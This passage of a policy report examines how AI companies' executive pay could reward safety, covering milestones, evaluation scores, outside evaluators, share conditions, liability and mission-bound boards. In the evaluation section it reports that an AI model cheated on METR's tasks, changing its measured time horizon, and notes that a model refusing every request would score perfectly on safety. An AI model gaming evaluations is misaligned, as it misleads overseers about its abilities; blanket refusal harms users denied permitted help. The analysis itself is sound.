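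- **Protection against theft.** The company is building computing systems that make it harder to steal a model. Outside specialists could try to break in, which is a better test than confirming that Anthropic has bought the equipment.
- **More safety staff.** Technical employees are moving to safety, security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). A company could relabel existing jobs, so an auditor would have to look at what those employees actually do.

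Deadlines can also make safety milestones less reliable. Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory. If executives earned a bonus for finishing the safety work by January, they would have a reason to say it was finished even if it wasn't. The board could instead pay the same amount whenever the work passed inspection, as long as training had not begun.

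A bonus for each completed goal rewards executives for the number they finish, regardless of difficulty. A single award that requires completing every goal can stop being an incentive after one failure, as Boeing's seven-goal award did. A committee could avoid both problems by paying for each goal separately and giving the hardest ones most of the weight.

### Evaluation scores

An evaluation is a set of tasks or questions that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers run many evaluations themselves and invite outsiders to run others. An evaluation score looks more objective than a roadmap grade, but people still have to decide how to mark the answers.

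METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how much those decisions matter. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. If a pay plan required new safeguards at 100 hours, whether executives had missed a deadline would depend on how those attempts were scored.

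A time horizon measures a model's ability, so a long one isn't a safety failure in itself. The measure would be more useful for deciding when a safety condition starts to apply than for deciding how much to pay. A safety score, such as the share of dangerous requests a model refuses, is closer to what a board wants to reward but easier to manipulate.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and the target is 92% on a test of 400 questions. The model has about a 10% chance of reaching the target by luck on a single test. If the company tests ten equally good versions and reports the best score, that chance rises to about 65%. The company could also train the model on similar questions, choose whichever published test suits it, or test one version and release another. Each of these methods would raise the score without reducing the danger to users.

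A committee can prevent much of this by naming the test, the scoring rule and the number of attempts before the year starts. An outside group should keep the questions secret and test the version that customers use. Over-refusal should be measured separately, because a model that refuses every request would score 100% for safety. Otherwise, executives might chase the bonus by making the product less useful, then lose interest in the measure when customers complained.

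### Outside evaluators' verdicts

An outside evaluator can weigh evidence that no single score captures. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

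Anthropic has already let METR review internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic would have had little reason to seek that estimate if its executives' pay had depended on a favourable one.

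A company can influence a verdict without asking anyone to lie, by choosing a sympathetic evaluator, narrowing the question, supplying evidence late or withholding some of it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research. The investigators described their review as brief, and WYSO reports that OpenAI gave them limited data and did not involve outsiders in investigating the breach of its own systems. A committee could easily assume that investigators who found no further problem had enough access to find one.

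For this reason, a pay plan should have at least three verdicts: pass, fail and not enough access. Executives should receive nothing for the third. Someone other than the executives should choose the evaluator and guarantee its access for several years, so that it doesn't lose its next assignment for giving a harsh verdict. Anthropic's trustees could do this, since they are not allowed to own shares in the company.

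Boards also shouldn't pay executives for avoiding objections from their own overseers. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two model delays and had caused others by asking for more information. If each request had cost the executives money, they would have had a reason to argue with the committee or tell it less.

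### What a delay costs an executive

Even a perfect measure of safety would achieve little if the bonus tied to it were too small. Suppose an executive owns $500 million of shares, and delaying a model for safety work would cut their value by 4%, or $20 million. If the executive earned a $2 million safety bonus for the delay, they would still be $18 million worse off than if they had released the model on time.

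A board could change this calculation by attaching the safety condition to the shares. If the executive would lose a tenth of them for skipping the work, releasing on time would cost $50 million. The board could also make the executive hold the shares for longer, so that temporary price changes matter less and later accidents matter more. Or it could protect the executive from the cost of a justified pause, for example by granting extra shares to make up for the fall in price.

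The table compares them. For deferral, it assumes that half of the 4% fall reverses before the executive can sell, and that releasing on time adds a 5% chance of an accident that halves the share price. The other rows assume that the executive sells before any accident.

| Pay terms | Wealth after delaying | Wealth after releasing on time | Better choice for the executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only | $480m | $500m | Release, by $20m |
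| $2m safety bonus | $482m | $500m | Release, by $18m |
| Safety condition on 10% of shares | $480m | $450m | Delay, by $30m |
| Longer deferral | $490m | $487.5m | Delay, by $2.5m |
| $2m bonus and protection from the fall | $502m | $500m | Delay, by $2m |

The condition on shares is the strongest, but it depends on the board enforcing it. If the executive thinks there is only a 30% chance of enforcement, the expected loss from releasing on time falls to $15 million and the delay is no longer worthwhile. The condition also works only on new or unvested shares, unless a founder agrees to put other shares at risk.

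Deferring pay requires no safety measure, which is an advantage because the measures are so unreliable. But it works only if the delay's cost is temporary and the accident hurts the share price. If a competitor permanently took the company's customers, the executive would lose the full $20 million however long the pay was deferred.

Protecting executives' pay from the effects of a safety pause removes the penalty for caution without punishing anyone. Shareholders may dislike compensating an executive for a loss that shareholders also bear, and an executive whose model was late for technical reasons could call the delay a safety pause. An independent body would have to confirm the reason for the delay, and the company would need a way to work out how much of a change in its share price the pause had caused.

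That would have been difficult on 30 November 2026. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on the day it announced its delay. An executive with $500 million of shares at the previous day's price would have gained almost $80 million. WPXI gives no reason for the rise, and the company had been listed for less than two weeks, so the announcement may have had little to do with it.

Still, the 4% loss in the example is an assumption, and some delays may cost shareholders nothing. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) includes an analyst's view that AI companies are asking investors to pay for their credibility on safety. If investors do value that credibility, being careful would cost executives less. But executives could also profit from announcing a delay and then wasting it, so the board would still have to check the safety work.

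Amodei said six weeks was a substantial delay for the company because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it.

### A serious incident in a record year

The executive in the earlier examples, with a $1.5 million target bonus and a 10% weight on safety, could still do very well in a year with a serious incident. Record revenue might bring the maximum financial score of 200%. With strategic goals on target and a safety score of zero, the formula would pay

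$1,500,000 × (0.80 × 200% + 0.10 × 100% + 0.10 × 0%) = $2,550,000

A committee would probably face pressure to cut that payout. But if the same revenue had raised the share price by 10%, the executive with $500 million of shares would have gained $50 million. Cancelling the entire bonus would offset about 5% of that gain, so the committee would also have to cut unvested shares to make a meaningful difference.

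The committee would also have to decide when it knew enough to set a penalty. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, and reports of the German website followed in September. A committee that set a penalty in August would not have known about the second case, so it would have done better to freeze the awards until outsiders had finished investigating.

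Directors at an AI developer may have reasons to be lenient. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's two newest directors run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, and that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm who sits on its compensation committee. Every director of OpenAI's non-profit parent except Kolter also sits on the company's board. A gate that depended on an outside finding would leave less to directors' judgement, but it would have to specify which incidents counted. A rule that cancelled all pay after any unauthorised access would give executives a strong reason not to look for it.

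### A rival's release

The opposite pressure arises when a safety goal becomes expensive. Suppose a board promises an executive $10 million in shares for completing a security programme before the next model's training begins. Halfway through the programme, a competitor releases a better model and customers start to leave. The executive asks the board to waive the goal and let training begin.

Holmström's informativeness principle suggests that the board has a case for adjusting the executive's revenue target, because the competitor's release helps explain why revenue fell. But the release provides no information about whether the executive completed the security programme, so the board has no reason to treat that goal as met. If directors decide to start training anyway, they should let the safety award lapse and explain the decision to shareholders.

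The board could reduce the conflict by extending the award's expiry date, as long as training still had to wait. Replacing a lapsed award with shares for staying at the company would weaken the incentive, as retention awards do under Britain's ban on bonuses for water company executives.

Three decisions in late 2026 would have tested such a plan. In September, Altman put off OpenAI's share offering until 2027, citing safety. Later that month, the company halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Anthropic delayed training in November. The companies' published pay terms do not appear to have rewarded these decisions, so executives can choose to delay without a safety bonus. But they made these choices after months of incidents, investigations and public criticism, and might choose differently when fewer people are watching.

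Ordinary bonus goals could have discouraged the same decisions. An executive with an award for launching GPT-6.1 by the end of the year would have lost it by listening to the researchers, and one with an award for completing a share offering would have lost money when OpenAI postponed the offering. A board that wants executives to feel free to delay should remove fixed launch dates from their bonus goals before it adds a safety bonus.

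### Proposals for changing AI pay

Detailed public proposals for tying AI executives' pay to safety are hard to find. Most published ideas apply instead to the people who judge risk or to the companies themselves.

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends removing the share-based conflict of interest described earlier. One reader objected that young companies may pay in shares because they don't have enough cash. That objection is reasonable for a small start-up but much weaker for Anthropic, whose share offering raised $81 billion.

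ZEW's *Safe AI Made in the EU*, a policy brief from a German economic research institute, proposes that the EU pay developers for reaching safety milestones. Developers capture much of the value of a more capable model but bear only a fraction of the harm a failure could cause, so they invest too little in making it safe. The EU would set the payments in advance and make them when a developer achieved a verifiable result.

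Public prizes would take the choice of goals away from executives, though officials would still need reliable tests. The prizes would also have to be very large to influence the leaders of the biggest companies. A $1 billion prize would add about 0.1% to the value of a $1 trillion company, so the executive with $500 million of shares would gain $500,000, a fortieth of the cost of the delay. A prize might matter more to a small developer or a university spin-off working on one safety problem.

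### Liability, regulation and mission-bound directors

Many critics of AI companies would rather change what a failure costs the company than adjust its bonus plan. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should document their safety decisions and face clear legal responsibility for harm. American courts can find a company negligent for ignoring a reasonable precaution even if its competitors ignore it too. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver, although few tugboats carried one.

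Liability can lower the value of executives' shares, so the penalty isn't limited to a small bonus. A $50 billion judgment against a company worth $1 trillion might lower its value by 5%, costing the executive $25 million. That is more than the delay would have cost the executive, but it is a deterrent only if the judgment is likely. Courts are slow, the cause of the harm may be hard to prove, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth.

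Kierans and colleagues also suggest offering a cap on liability to developers that earn a safety certificate, following American nuclear law. A government could make an approved executive pay plan one condition of the certificate, as California does for electric utilities. The cap would weaken the deterrent against the largest disasters, so the government would need to require more than good paperwork before granting the certificate.

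Regulation can stop a release even if executives think delay is unprofitable. In his November essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless they have better safeguards. Such rules would ease the problem of a rival's release, at least among companies under the same law.

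Existing penalties are far smaller than the incentives they must overcome. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework. At a company worth $1 trillion, one fine of that size would reduce the value of the executive's $500 million holding by about $500. Stronger rules face political opposition, and ABC News lists competition, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles to slowing down. Regulators would also need to measure dangerous abilities, so they would face many of the same problems as a compensation committee.

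Another approach is to change what directors may consider. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with two state attorneys general require its directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes that corporate law require AI start-ups to have a board committee on AI safety. Such directors could order a delay without needing a number to justify it.

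Safety committees need information and people to investigate it. OpenAI's committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff. It has requested two delays, which shows that it can act, but the public doesn't know which models were delayed or why.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that mission-bound boards still face strong pressure from employees and business partners, who profit from growth and are hard to replace. OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of ordinary shareholders, but not of these groups. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and he returned within days.

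The employees may have acted mainly out of loyalty to Altman or anger at how the board had treated him, so the episode doesn't prove that their shares decided the outcome. But it suggests that directors with no financial stake can struggle to enforce a decision when most of the staff have a stake. A board that wanted the power to order a long pause might therefore have to protect ordinary employees from financial losses as well. If 5,000 employees each stood to lose $200,000, like the employee in the earlier example, covering their losses would cost $1 billion.
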